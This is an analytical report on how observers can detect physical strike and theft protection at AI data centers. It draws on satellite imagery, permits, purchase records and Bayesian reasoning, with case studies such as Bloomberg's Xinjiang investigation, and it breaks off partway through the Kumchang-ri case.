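Burial is the hardest form of strike protection to carry out unnoticed. A hall 100 meters long and 100 meters wide, with its floor 20 meters below ground, would require digging out 200,000 cubic meters of earth, or 20,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each.

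The real number would be higher because soil loosens when it is dug up, typically expanding by about a quarter, which brings the total to 25,000 loads. If the crew clears the hole in 100 working days of ten hours, a full truck leaves every two and a half minutes. The 20-meter sides would collapse if the builder cut them straight down without supports. If they slope at 45 degrees, the hole is 140 meters across at the top and its volume rises to about 290,000 cubic meters, before any loosening.

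Piled 5 meters high, the 250,000 cubic meters of excavated soil would cover 5 hectares, or about seven soccer fields. The owner may later put some of it back over the finished hall, where a layer 5 meters thick would take 50,000 cubic meters. An analyst who sees the heap shrink while the building disappears under soil has good evidence of overhead cover.

The depth of an excavation is better evidence of a buried hall than its volume. The Ajman site has a footprint of 100,000 square meters, and lowering all of it by 2 meters would also move 200,000 cubic meters. Analysts can measure depth from shadows too. With the sun at 45 degrees, the edge of a 20-meter hole casts a 20-meter shadow on the floor, compared with perhaps 5 meters for an ordinary basement. Two images of the same place from different angles give a more exact figure.

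Tunneling into a hillside leaves less to see than digging an open hole, because the rock comes out through a portal that may be only a few meters wide. The usual signs are the portal, a new road leading to it and a growing heap of broken rock nearby. An owner can make the heap less obvious by dumping the rock in an old quarry, or avoid most of these signs by moving into an existing mine. Radar may show the ground sinking above a shallow tunnel, but a deep one in hard rock may leave no trace at the surface.

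*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check each other's AI projects, including methods of finding underground construction. Geophysical instruments, which detect disturbances such as ground vibrations, are already used for this and would make it harder to build an underground data center in secret. But Scher and Thiergart caution that these instruments alone may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction, such as subways, mines, storage caverns and military shelters.

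A running data center differs from most of these in the heat it gives off. Even a site that draws cold water from a lake to hide its chillers has to return that water warmer, and SatVu lists thermal contamination of water among the things its images can show. A gigawatt of heat would warm the top 2 meters of 10 square kilometers of still water by 1 °C in a day if none of it escaped to the air or mixed deeper. A 10-megawatt bunker would warm a hundredth of that area, which is much harder to pick out among streams, shallows and factory outlets.

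### How accurate the best public work is

Epoch AI's estimates of how much power data centers use are the best evidence of what outsiders can learn. Epoch AI first looks for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a substation, which rarely occur together at a warehouse or factory. Its analysts then count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter. They have used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to estimate the power available to the computers.

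At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, though Epoch AI has not found errors that large. Where it had another figure to compare, such as a count of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the model is at new sites. Epoch AI's overall error estimate is a better guide. It puts the power figure within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the model gave 100 megawatts, there would be an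 80 percent chance that the true figure was between about 70 and 140.

The method also depends on recognizing the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external fans. Several of the sharpest close-ups in Epoch AI's published method come from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft, and nobody can count on being able to fly over a rival's territory.

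Satellite images can also help show when a data center is operating. A turning fan leaves colored streaks in an image because the sensor records the colors a fraction of a second apart. Epoch AI took such streaks, together with finished construction, as evidence that the first Huawei building was operating by June 2025. Nine months later, condensed water vapor above the towers suggested that it was still running.

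These are good results for a small institute that relies largely on public sources, but they concern quantity. The equivalent for protection would be an estimate of the largest weapon a roof could withstand, which depends on the slab's thickness and the steel inside it. There seems to be no public record of anyone making such estimates for data centers and checking them afterward.

### Sites that try not to be found

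Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful than Epoch AI that an outsider can recognize an AI site. They think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that analysts may struggle to tell either from other industrial buildings. They consider cooling the most promising clue. Thermal images might also help, because a data center runs day and night and may stay within a narrow temperature range.

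Epoch AI does distinguish AI facilities from others at Huawei's campus, where it judges that two zones have enough cooling for AI work and a third does not. Epoch AI and Scher and Thiergart disagree less than they appear to, because they consider different cases. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that is breaking an agreement and will spend billions to hide it. Epoch AI mostly studies owners who advertise their sites, and it starts from news reports, company statements and earlier finds. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that an analyst may not be able to pick out even a very large data center without knowing roughly where to look.

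Scher and Thiergart think it may be possible to detect secret sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Twenty clusters of 5,000 would hold 100,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to train a single model across scattered sites with an acceptable loss of efficiency.

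Spreading the chips across separate buildings would also protect the work from a strike, but a satellite image of any one building would show no protection. Satellite images are therefore much better evidence that a particular site is fortified than that a country's AI work is vulnerable.

### Covers, decoys and blackouts

An owner can also deliberately block the view with a temporary roof over a foundation, though builders also use these roofs for legitimate reasons, such as keeping out rain. In February 2026, before the war with Iran, a Planet Labs satellite photographed a new roof over a previously destroyed building at the Isfahan nuclear site, according to a caption in Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images*. Whatever the roof's purpose, it prevented optical satellites from following the work beneath it.

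Decoys are cheap to build if they only have to look convincing in optical images. A light shed with rows of metal boxes beside it resembles a small data center, and a thin layer of soil over an empty hall resembles a bunker. A decoy that also has to look convincing in thermal images is harder to build because it must give off heat all day, and matching a 50-megawatt site takes 50 megawatts. It is easier to make a real site look less important than it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

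Outsiders sometimes can't get satellite images that exist. Shortly after the Iran war began on February 28, 2026, Planet Labs and Vantor, the two American companies that supply much of the world's commercial imagery, restricted images of the region. They said at the time that no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet's restrictions covered all of Iran, nearby allied bases and the Gulf states, and the company soon delayed its images by 14 days.

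In early April, Planet went further and told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict region from March 9 onward, and that it expected to do so until the conflict ended (Al-Monitor, 2026). The US government had asked all imagery providers to do the same, though compliance was voluntary, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Vantor applied its own access controls, according to New Space Economy's *Satellite Imagery Blackout* (2026).

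The cutoff came about a week after drones hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. If owners in the Gulf began to hang nets or build walls around their chillers that spring, Planet's customers would have had no pictures of the work. The evidence may survive a blackout like this, because Planet could release the images later, and they could show the inside of a building that had since been roofed. But they would arrive too late for a rival deciding whether to worry.

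Open-source investigators kept working during the blackout and challenged official accounts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Europe's free Sentinel images remained available for at least part of the war. One, reproduced in TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, shows smoke from an oil depot in Oman two days after an Iranian drone set it on fire. At 10 meters per pixel, such an image can show a burning depot or a large excavation, but not a net. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites don't depend on these suppliers, so the blackout mainly widened the gap between what they and everyone else could see.

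### What shows at each stage

| Stage | Strike protection that may show | Theft protection that may show |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and layout | Distance to the boundary, gaps between buildings | Route of the fence, number of gates |
| Excavation and foundations | Depth of the hall, footings for a heavy roof, trenches for buried lines | Almost nothing |
| Framing and roofing | Massive walls, a concrete roof slab before its membrane goes on | Almost nothing, since secure rooms come later |
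| Cooling and power equipment | Walls and nets around it, separated groups of spares | Fences around the yard |
| Operation | Nets or air defenses added later, heat from a buried hall | Guard posts, checks at the gate |

Satellites show strike protection far better than theft protection, and the best time to look is after excavation starts and before the roof is closed. Strike protection has to be large because it stops explosions or puts distance between them and the equipment. Most theft protection is indoor equipment and procedures, which satellites can't detect at any stage.

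A satellite image that shows strike protection is stronger evidence than one that shows none, because jamming equipment and spare capacity at distant sites are hard to see, and nets can go up in days. An observer who starts after construction can still check the cooling yard, but has to learn about the roof and foundations from someone else's archived images or from construction paperwork.

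## What permits, purchases and construction records can show

A roof's thickness is hard to judge from above, but the building's structural drawings show it. Owners in the United States normally have to file these drawings with a city or county before they build. The International Building Code, which most American jurisdictions have adopted in some form, also requires the drawings to state the loads the designers allowed for.

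A roof designed to carry several tonnes per square meter over a whole hall is strong evidence of overhead cover. A light steel roof typically has to carry about 100 kilograms per square meter of workers and tools, plus any snow. A concrete slab one meter thick weighs 2,400 kilograms per square meter, and 5 meters of soil would add about 9,000. Rooftop chillers are heavy too, but the drawings show where they stand.

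Outsiders rarely see these drawings, so they mostly have to work from records that owners file for other reasons or that suppliers and builders leave behind.

| Record | What it can show about protection | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning file | Layout, distance to the boundary, height of walls, basements | Interior rooms, alarms |
| Structural drawings | Thickness of roof and walls, size of footings | Nothing important, but agencies often withhold them |
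| Air permit | Number, make and output of generators and turbines | Walls or covers around them |
| Grid and water applications | Power demand, separate supply routes, water intakes | Exact routes of buried lines |
| Tender | The specification the buyer wants | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contractors' filings and project lists | Who did specialized work and for how much | Details under confidentiality agreements |
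| Customs data | Supplier, date and rough type of imported goods | The site where they ended up |
| Job advertisements | Guards, staff vetting, security clearances | Which site, and whether the company hired anyone |

Job advertisements are among the few public signs of procedures that protect against theft. A company that advertises for insider-threat investigators and escorts with security clearances is probably tightening its rules.

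Planning files can also show that what looks like a blast wall in overhead images was built to block noise. If neighbors complain about the chillers, the owner may have to commission a noise study, and the engineers may recommend a 6-meter wall.

### What an air permit contains

Air permits for backup generators are the easiest of these records to find in the United States. Amazon owns 14 large data centers within 30 miles of each other along the Columbia River in Oregon. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) explains that each data center needs such a permit, though maintenance requires running the generators only about 12 hours a year.

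A file from the state environmental regulator, Virginia DEQ (2026), gives the street address of a data center in Sterling and lists what its owner, Vantage, applied to build in March 2023. The list includes 40 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each and eight gas turbines. The generators total 110 megawatts, so an outsider can roughly judge how much of the site could run without the grid or the turbines. If a regulator asks applicants to model how the exhaust spreads, the application also gives the position of every exhaust stack, which shows whether the generators stand in one row or in separate groups.

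Owners generally have to apply for permits before they build, so an application can alert an observer in time to order satellite images of the foundations. But owners don't always build what they applied for. The developers of Project Hercules in Virginia asked for permits for 280 generators on April 9, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*. Stricter rules applied to applications after July 1, which gave developers a reason to ask early for everything they might want.

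Other sites have more equipment than their permit files show. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reported that thermal drone footage showed dozens of gas-powered generators running without permits at a partly built AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey. According to The Texas Tribune, developers at the Stargate site in Abilene had built 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators and wanted 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. They had used minor air permits, which require little or no public notice and are more common for dry cleaners. Someone who read only the early paperwork would have expected a much smaller site.

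### Sorting the purchases

An order for equipment can be better evidence of purpose than a finished building, because the buyer has to tell the supplier what the equipment must withstand. Some goods have few uses besides protecting against explosions or, in other cases, stopping thieves, but the largest orders are usually not evidence of either purpose.

| Purchase | Points to | What would make it better evidence | Other explanations |
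|---|---|---|---|
| Blast valves and blast doors | Strikes | Enough valves for the hall's whole airflow; a high pressure rating | Shelters for staff, a chemical plant nearby |
| Tunneling contract | Strikes | A cavern wide enough for racks, with separate cooling tunnels | Cable tunnels, drainage, scarce land |
| Walled or buried cooling | Strikes | Walls specified to resist pressure and fragments | Noise, frost |
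| Exit screening | Theft | Scanners set to find small storage drives | Theft of spare parts |
| Intrusion sensors | Theft | Sensors inside the server rooms | An insurer's standard terms |
| Secure-room fittings | Theft | Soundproof doors, filters against leaking signals | A government customer |
| Generators | Neither | Weeks of fuel, protected separate groups (strikes) | Ordinary power cuts |
| Ordinary concrete | Neither | A thick slab over the hall (strikes) | Floors and foundations |

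In a purchase order, an item's specifications are often more useful than its name. A supplier might call several different products a "security door" but specify them differently. Suppliers rate burglar-resistant doors by how many minutes they resist tools, fire doors by how long they resist flames, and blast doors by the pressure they can take. Chemical plants also buy blast doors for their control rooms, often rated for only a few pounds per square inch. A door that has to survive a nearby bomb needs a far higher rating.

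Shelters and blast doors may also reflect local building rules. Finland and Switzerland require shelters in many new buildings. Chinese law requires new civilian buildings in cities to have basements that can serve as air-raid shelters, so a search of Chinese tenders for blast doors would return many apartment blocks.

The number of blast valves ordered can help distinguish a shelter from a protected data hall. Suppose each valve lets through 5 cubic meters of air a second (an invented figure). Fifty people in a shelter need about half a cubic meter a second, so one valve for incoming air and one for outgoing air are enough. Cooling a 100-megawatt hall with air would take 5,500 cubic meters a second, which requires 1,100 valves for incoming air and another 1,100 for outgoing air. An order for four valves is probably for a shelter, while an order for 2,000 would be hard to explain without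 a data hall. But a water-cooled hall might need only a handful of valves, so the count is weak evidence until the analyst knows how the site is cooled.

Generator counts have the same problem. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* counts about 10,500 generators that Virginia has permitted for data centers. The average is around 20 per data center, but two dozen campuses have permits for more than 100 each. Vantage's 40 are therefore not unusual, and even 100 would only suggest a big campus.

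Fuel storage is more informative. A 2,750-kilowatt generator at full load burns roughly 700 liters of diesel an hour, so Vantage's 40 generators would need about 670,000 liters for one day and 9.4 million for two weeks. Data centers commonly store enough for a day or two. An owner who applied to install tanks holding two weeks' supply would be preparing for a long interruption to both grid power and fuel deliveries, caused by an attack or perhaps a hurricane.

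An invoice for the total amount of concrete is close to useless for telling whether a roof was thickened against strikes. A one-meter roof over a hall 100 meters square takes 10,000 cubic meters, the same as ordinary 20-centimeter floors for five halls of that size. The builder's schedule would show where the concrete went.

### From the supplier to the site

Scher and Thiergart think governments would do better to track AI chips from the factory than to search for hidden data centers, because fewer than 20 plants make advanced chips. Protective construction has no such bottleneck, since thousands of companies sell concrete, steel and pipe. Blast valves may be a partial exception because their makers are more specialized. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers. The same approach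 might reveal protected ones if suppliers cooperate.

A purchase record may not show where the equipment is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. Analysts often know who owns a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars but not where it is, and they are unlikely to have more success tracing a steel door to a site.

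Customs data are of limited use. The international tariff system puts steel doors and windows in a single category, so a blast door and a garage door can have the same code. American ship manifests, which commercial services sell, contain fuller descriptions, but importers can ask the government to keep their names confidential. Owners can also hide an AI data center in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that equipment can then arrive in ordinary shipments, and that staff coming and going will not attract attention.

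### Bloomberg's data centers in the desert

The best-known attempt to study Chinese AI data centers through paperwork looked at their chips rather than their protection. In 2025, Bloomberg reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for projects in the western region of Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai province. According to *China's Plans to Make AI a Utility* (2025), a Bloomberg podcast about the investigation, authorities had approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies planned to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from export to China.

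According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 70 percent of the planned computing capacity was to go into a single compound in Yiwu County, and the projects together would need more than 14,000 servers.

Bloomberg then checked the documents by sending reporter James Mayger to Xinjiang for three days with coordinates from its data team. He found construction under way and large, almost windowless buildings of three to five stories where the team had said they would be. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

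The investigation established that the plans existed and that at least some building had followed, but not that the chips had arrived. The outside of a windowless building doesn't show which chips it holds, or whether it holds any. Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought that all of China had about 25,000 restricted chips, less than a quarter of the number planned. The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would get the rest, and Bloomberg acknowledged that the plans could all be aspirational.

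Even planned quantities can be misread. For a project by the energy company Nyocor, Bloomberg reported 625 servers and about 2,100 chips, while Tom's Hardware reported 625 servers and about 5,000 chips. Each server holds eight chips, so 625 servers would hold 5,000. Bloomberg's chip count is probably for the first phase, which Tom's Hardware puts at 250 servers and 2,000 chips. An analyst counting blast valves in a similar file could also mistake the first order for the finished site's total.

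### CSET's military contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used purchase records on a larger scale. Their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers first searched procurement notices for Chinese keywords related to AI, then classified each result twice, once with longer keyword lists and once with a language model. If the two classifications disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. The model also extracted each contract's value, winner and other bidders, and the team checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. Of the 338 that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves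 as state-owned.

A search for protective equipment could work the same way, with terms such as "blast valve" and "tunnel ventilation" in place of the AI keywords, but it would have the same gaps. McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents, so they don't claim that their notices represent everything the military buys. A batch of notices from early 2023 was missing, which kept them from drawing firm conclusions about growth over the whole period. They also had trouble determining who owned many of the companies.

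The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That would pay for less than 2 percent of the Abilene site, so these notices probably don't include contracts for a giant military data center, if one exists.

An award notice shows that a buyer chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered. It also contains less technical detail than the earlier request for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, therefore examines thousands of the military's requests from the same two years. For protective equipment, the request would be more useful because it would state the pressure a door must withstand. But a request doesn't show that anyone won the contract or built the equipment, so an analyst would want both documents and a photograph of the result.

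### What each country leaves on file

The United States publishes far more about its data centers than China or the Gulf states do. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) is a public list of the state's permits, current to September 8, and people can request documents that are not on it. Some permits name companies that most readers wouldn't recognize, but this is a small obstacle. Virginia DEQ (2023), for example, issued a permit to SI NVA02D, LLC that gives the make, model and output of the firm's newest generator. Business Insider mapped 1,240 sites by collecting generator permits from every state and tracing the applicants to their parent companies, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a blog post that analyzes the data.

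American records have gaps too. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a 2026 paper on the largest commercial sites, used a commercial dataset that covered 675 of them but gave power capacity for only 397. Public-records laws often let agencies withhold trade secrets and drawings whose release would endanger a building. A data center on a military base usually needs no county building permit, and some Pentagon contracts are classified.

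China discloses more than its reputation suggests, but unevenly. Andy Lin, who led Bloomberg's investigation, was surprised that companies openly declared plans to use so many banned chips. Local governments routinely publish approvals and tenders, and even the military advertises some contracts. But China's procurement law exempts purchases that involve state secrets, and a protected military site would be an obvious candidate for that exemption. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, warns that some countries deliberately underreport sensitive projects and that its own data have gaps, particularly for China.

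Even less information is public in the Gulf. The UAE has no general freedom-of-information law, most planning files are not public, and companies with ties to the state own many of the large sites. Outsiders depend on announcements, press reports, and foreign partners' filings in their home countries. The UAE's underground plans, for instance, became known through the press. An American company's reports to its shareholders may describe a project in Abu Dhabi, but US law keeps its applications to export chips there confidential.

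### Why open countries look more hardened

Suppose an open country and a closed country each have 100 AI data centers, 20 of them with strike protection. In the open country, records show the protection at 80 percent of those 20 sites, so an outsider finds 16. In the closed country, records show it at 10 percent, so the outsider finds two. The open country appears to have protected eight times as many sites, although the true numbers are equal. If the closed country had protected 60 sites, the outsider would find six, still fewer than in the open country.

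Analysts can't easily make this correction for a closed country. They don't know what share of its protected sites appears in the records, and they can't infer from the few sites they find how many they missed.

Chinese analysts who compared American building permits with those published in China could therefore conclude that the United States was fortifying much faster, when it was only filing more public records. American analysts may take a lack of Chinese records as a sign that little protection exists, or they may assume the worst about whatever they can't see.

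The bias also exists within a country. A private company needs a building permit to add a thick roof, but an army doing the same on its own base may leave no public record. Large sites leave more records than small ones, partly because they have more staff and a higher public profile, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Records also tend to make owners look more worried about strikes than about thieves, because a new slab needs an engineer's drawings but a new rule on exit searches needs only a memo.

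Withheld drawings do not establish which kind of protection a data center has. Agencies may withhold plans for water plants and courthouses as well as for protected sites, and a company may ask for confidentiality to keep competitors from seeing its cooling design.

Satellite images are fairer evidence than permits for comparing countries, because satellites pass over open and closed countries alike. An analyst could count walled cooling yards or heavy foundations in both from the images alone. But the analyst would still have used permits to decide where to look in the open country, and might miss the most protected sites in the closed one.

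## How much an observation should change a judgment

When observers find a thick roof in a satellite image or a set of drawings, how much it should change their judgment depends on two numbers. The base rate is how common a feature or purpose is among comparable sites. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another.

The rates in this example are invented, because there seem to be no published measurements for data centers. Suppose owners built 50 of 1,000 comparable AI data centers, or 5 percent, to survive a state's attack. Of those 50 sites, 70 percent have heavy overhead cover that anyone who looks can see. Of the other 950, 5 percent have the same cover for some other reason.

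Observers will then find heavy cover at 35 of the sites that can survive an attack and at 47 or 48 of the others. If they know only that a site has heavy cover, the chance that its owner built it to survive an attack is 35 out of 82.5, or about 42 percent.

Odds give the same answer with less arithmetic:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 70 divided by 5, or 14, so the new odds are 14 to 19. That is 14 chances in 33, or 42 percent.

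The heavy cover raises the chance that the site is attack-proof more than eightfold, but the site probably still has some other purpose. Although few of the 950 other sites have heavy cover, there are so many of these sites that they account for most of the covered ones. The fact that 70 percent of attack-proof sites have heavy cover therefore doesn't mean that a covered site is 70 percent likely to be attack-proof.

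A double fence is a much weaker indicator. If 95 percent of the sites built to survive an attack have one and 90 percent of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and finding one raises the chance that a site was built to survive an attack from 5 percent to 5.3 percent.

| Observation | Sites built to survive an attack | Other sites | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterward, starting from 5% |
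|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy overhead cover | 70% | 5% | 14 | 42% |
| No heavy cover | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 1.6% |
| Double fence | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| No double fence | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

A missing double fence is more informative than one that is present, because its absence halves the chance. But observers will rarely find a site without a double fence.

These figures apply only to whether a site would survive an attack. Judging how well it is protected against thieves requires a separate set, in which heavy cover may have a ratio close to 1, because owners who fear thieves have little reason to thicken a roof.

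### How far the answer depends on the starting figure

Observers can agree that a roof's cover has a likelihood ratio of 14 and still reach very different conclusions. An observer who starts at 1 percent moves to 12 percent, while one who starts at 20 percent moves to 78 percent. More photographs of the roof won't resolve the difference, because the observers disagree about what other sites are like.

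The starting figure depends on which sites count as comparable. The base rate may differ between large data centers worldwide, those within drone range of a hostile neighbor, and those that run a government's military software. A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer known cases from which to estimate the rate.

The ratio is also uncertain. If it could be between 5 and 30, the chance after seeing the cover could be between 21 and 61 percent, so reporting "42 percent" would be far too precise. The ratio falls when more owners have an ordinary reason to install the feature. If insurers began to ask for heavy cover and 35 percent of the other sites had it, the ratio would drop to 2, and seeing the cover would raise the chance only to about 10 percent.

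Analysts can also misread an image, which weakens the evidence. Suppose they recognize heavy cover 80 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary roof for heavy cover 10 percent of the time. Among the 1,000 sites, they will report heavy cover at about 30 of those that can survive an attack and about 128 of the others. Most of those 128 reports are mistakes about ordinary roofs. A report of heavy cover therefore has a ratio of only 4.4 and raises the chance to about 19 percent instead of 42 percent.

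A small rate of false alarms weakens the evidence this much because ordinary roofs are common. Reducing false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent would restore most of the lost value, even if the analysts still missed a fifth of the real cover. Checking one suspicious roof against its drawings may therefore be more useful than searching a hundred more images.

### Features with a shared cause

If two observations are independent under each explanation, an observer can multiply their ratios. Suppose a site has heavy cover over both its data hall and its air ducts, and that covered ducts, taken alone, also have a ratio of 14. The combined ratio is 196, which would raise the chance from 5 percent to 91 percent.

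But an owner who buries a hall covers the ducts at the same time, so the observer has counted one decision twice. If every buried hall has covered ducts, seeing the ducts adds no information, and the chance stays at 42 percent.

The ratio for a second feature should be calculated only from sites that already have the first. Suppose that, among sites with heavy cover over the hall, 95 percent of those built to survive an attack also have covered ducts, compared with 80 percent of the rest. Covered ducts then have a ratio of about 1.2, and finding them raises the chance that a site was built to survive an attack to 47 percent. They are still some evidence, but far weaker than the 91 percent figure would suggest.

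A second feature is useful evidence only if it required a separate decision from the first. For example, an owner who buried a hall in an old mine only because the space was cheap would have little reason to pay for two groups of chillers half a kilometer apart, each behind its own blast wall.

Sources can share a cause in the same way. Three newspapers that quote one official count as one source. Two analysts who read the same satellite image may correct each other's mistakes, but both can misread the same shadow, so a new image from another angle would help more.

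### When nothing shows

A missing feature is also evidence, but only to the extent that observers would have seen it if it were there. In the invented example, a site without heavy cover has only a 1.6 percent chance of having been built to survive an attack. That figure holds only if nobody could overlook the cover. The next table shows how the figure changes when observers can miss it.

| Chance of noticing heavy cover that is there | Likelihood ratio when observers notice none | Chance afterward, starting from 5% |
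|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| 20% | 0.87 | 4.4% |
| 0% | 1 | 5% |

A good image from the weeks when the roof slab was exposed is near the top of this table, while an image of only the finished white roof is near the bottom and should hardly change an observer's judgment. Seeing no indoor theft protection in a satellite image, or no nets and cooling walls at a half-finished site, should also hardly change it.

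### Signals and indices

The example so far assumes that owners don't care what observers think. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis considered states that do care, and distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state says or does to convey a message, and a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe would be hard to fake, either because producing it takes a lot of money or effort or because it is closely tied to what the state can or will do.

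A ministry's statement that a roof is thick because of storms and a company's boast that its site is bombproof are signals. The heat a site gives off is an index of its power use, because no owner can avoid producing it.

A meter of reinforced concrete is evidence of what a roof can withstand. It is weaker evidence of motive, because a frightened owner and an ambitious one would pour the same slab. Observers also usually have only an overhead image of the slab, and a cheap decoy may look the same.

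Jervis also warned that a state that learns which indices its rivals trust can try to manipulate them. In the invented example, suppose half of the owners with attack-proof sites disguise their cover. Observers then see it at 35 percent of those sites instead of 70, the ratio falls from 14 to 7, and visible cover raises the chance that a site is attack-proof to 27 percent. Suppose some of the other owners also put up dummy cover to discourage an attack, so that 20 percent of their sites seem to have it. The ratio then falls below 2, and the chance falls to about 8 percent.

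The best indicators are those an owner can't change without giving up something he wants. An owner who removes the blast walls around his chillers to look harmless leaves the chillers exposed. He can look harmless and stay protected only by using protection that observers can't see, such as rented standby servers.

### What inspectors can settle

A visit can reveal things that pictures can't, if the owner allows one. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of technologies to explain why states have agreed to inspections of some and refused them for others.

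Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It is high if the military version looks different, has its own development path, goes to different places and takes a long time to convert from civilian use. When it is low, states need closer monitoring to catch a violation.

The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes states less willing to let inspectors in, because inspecting something a country uses everywhere may reveal much more than the treaty covers, including industrial secrets and weaknesses that would help an attacker choose targets.

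| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements that limit inspections or rely on each side's own intelligence: aircraft, warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Hardly any workable agreements: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

Rockets moved from one cell of this table to another between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flights. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known above-ground launch centers, while the missiles had moved into hardened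 silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. In this case, strike protection made the purpose of the rockets clearer, because launch pads for scientific satellites are not hardened.

Early military satellites were easy to tell from civilian ones, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

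Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies in 29 historical episodes and judged that 23 episodes strongly support it. The test is broad, but they graded both properties themselves, mostly as high or low, and politics also affected whether states reached agreements.

The study's cases include only weapons and the vehicles that deliver them, not data centers. Components such as microprocessors are also left out, and according to the study, most of the excluded technologies would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. An inspection to determine what an AI data center computes would probably face both problems.

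A question about the data center's roof is easier to answer, because an inspector could measure the slab and look at the walls around the chillers without entering the data hall. States have accepted similarly limited inspections of aircraft and warships. The owner might still object, because knowing the slab's thickness would give the inspector a good idea of which bomb would go through it.

Inspecting theft protection would expose more than inspecting strike protection, because the inspector would have to see how the alarms work, how the guards search people and who may open which door. A thief would want the same information. An owner might allow such an inspection by an auditor he had chosen, but probably not by a rival state.

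### Kumchang-ri, the empty tunnels

In some nuclear cases, outsiders judged a site from a distance and someone later looked inside. In 1998, the United States suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant in huge caverns at Kumchang-ri, northwest of its nuclear center at Yongbyon. Such a plant would have violated a 1994 agreement that froze the country's nuclear program.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* lists what aroused suspicion. The excavation was about 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. South Korean reports described a large military force around the area and a high-voltage wire around an artificial lake. Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition politician, said the dam, the wiring and the elite engineers proved the site was nuclear. He predicted that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

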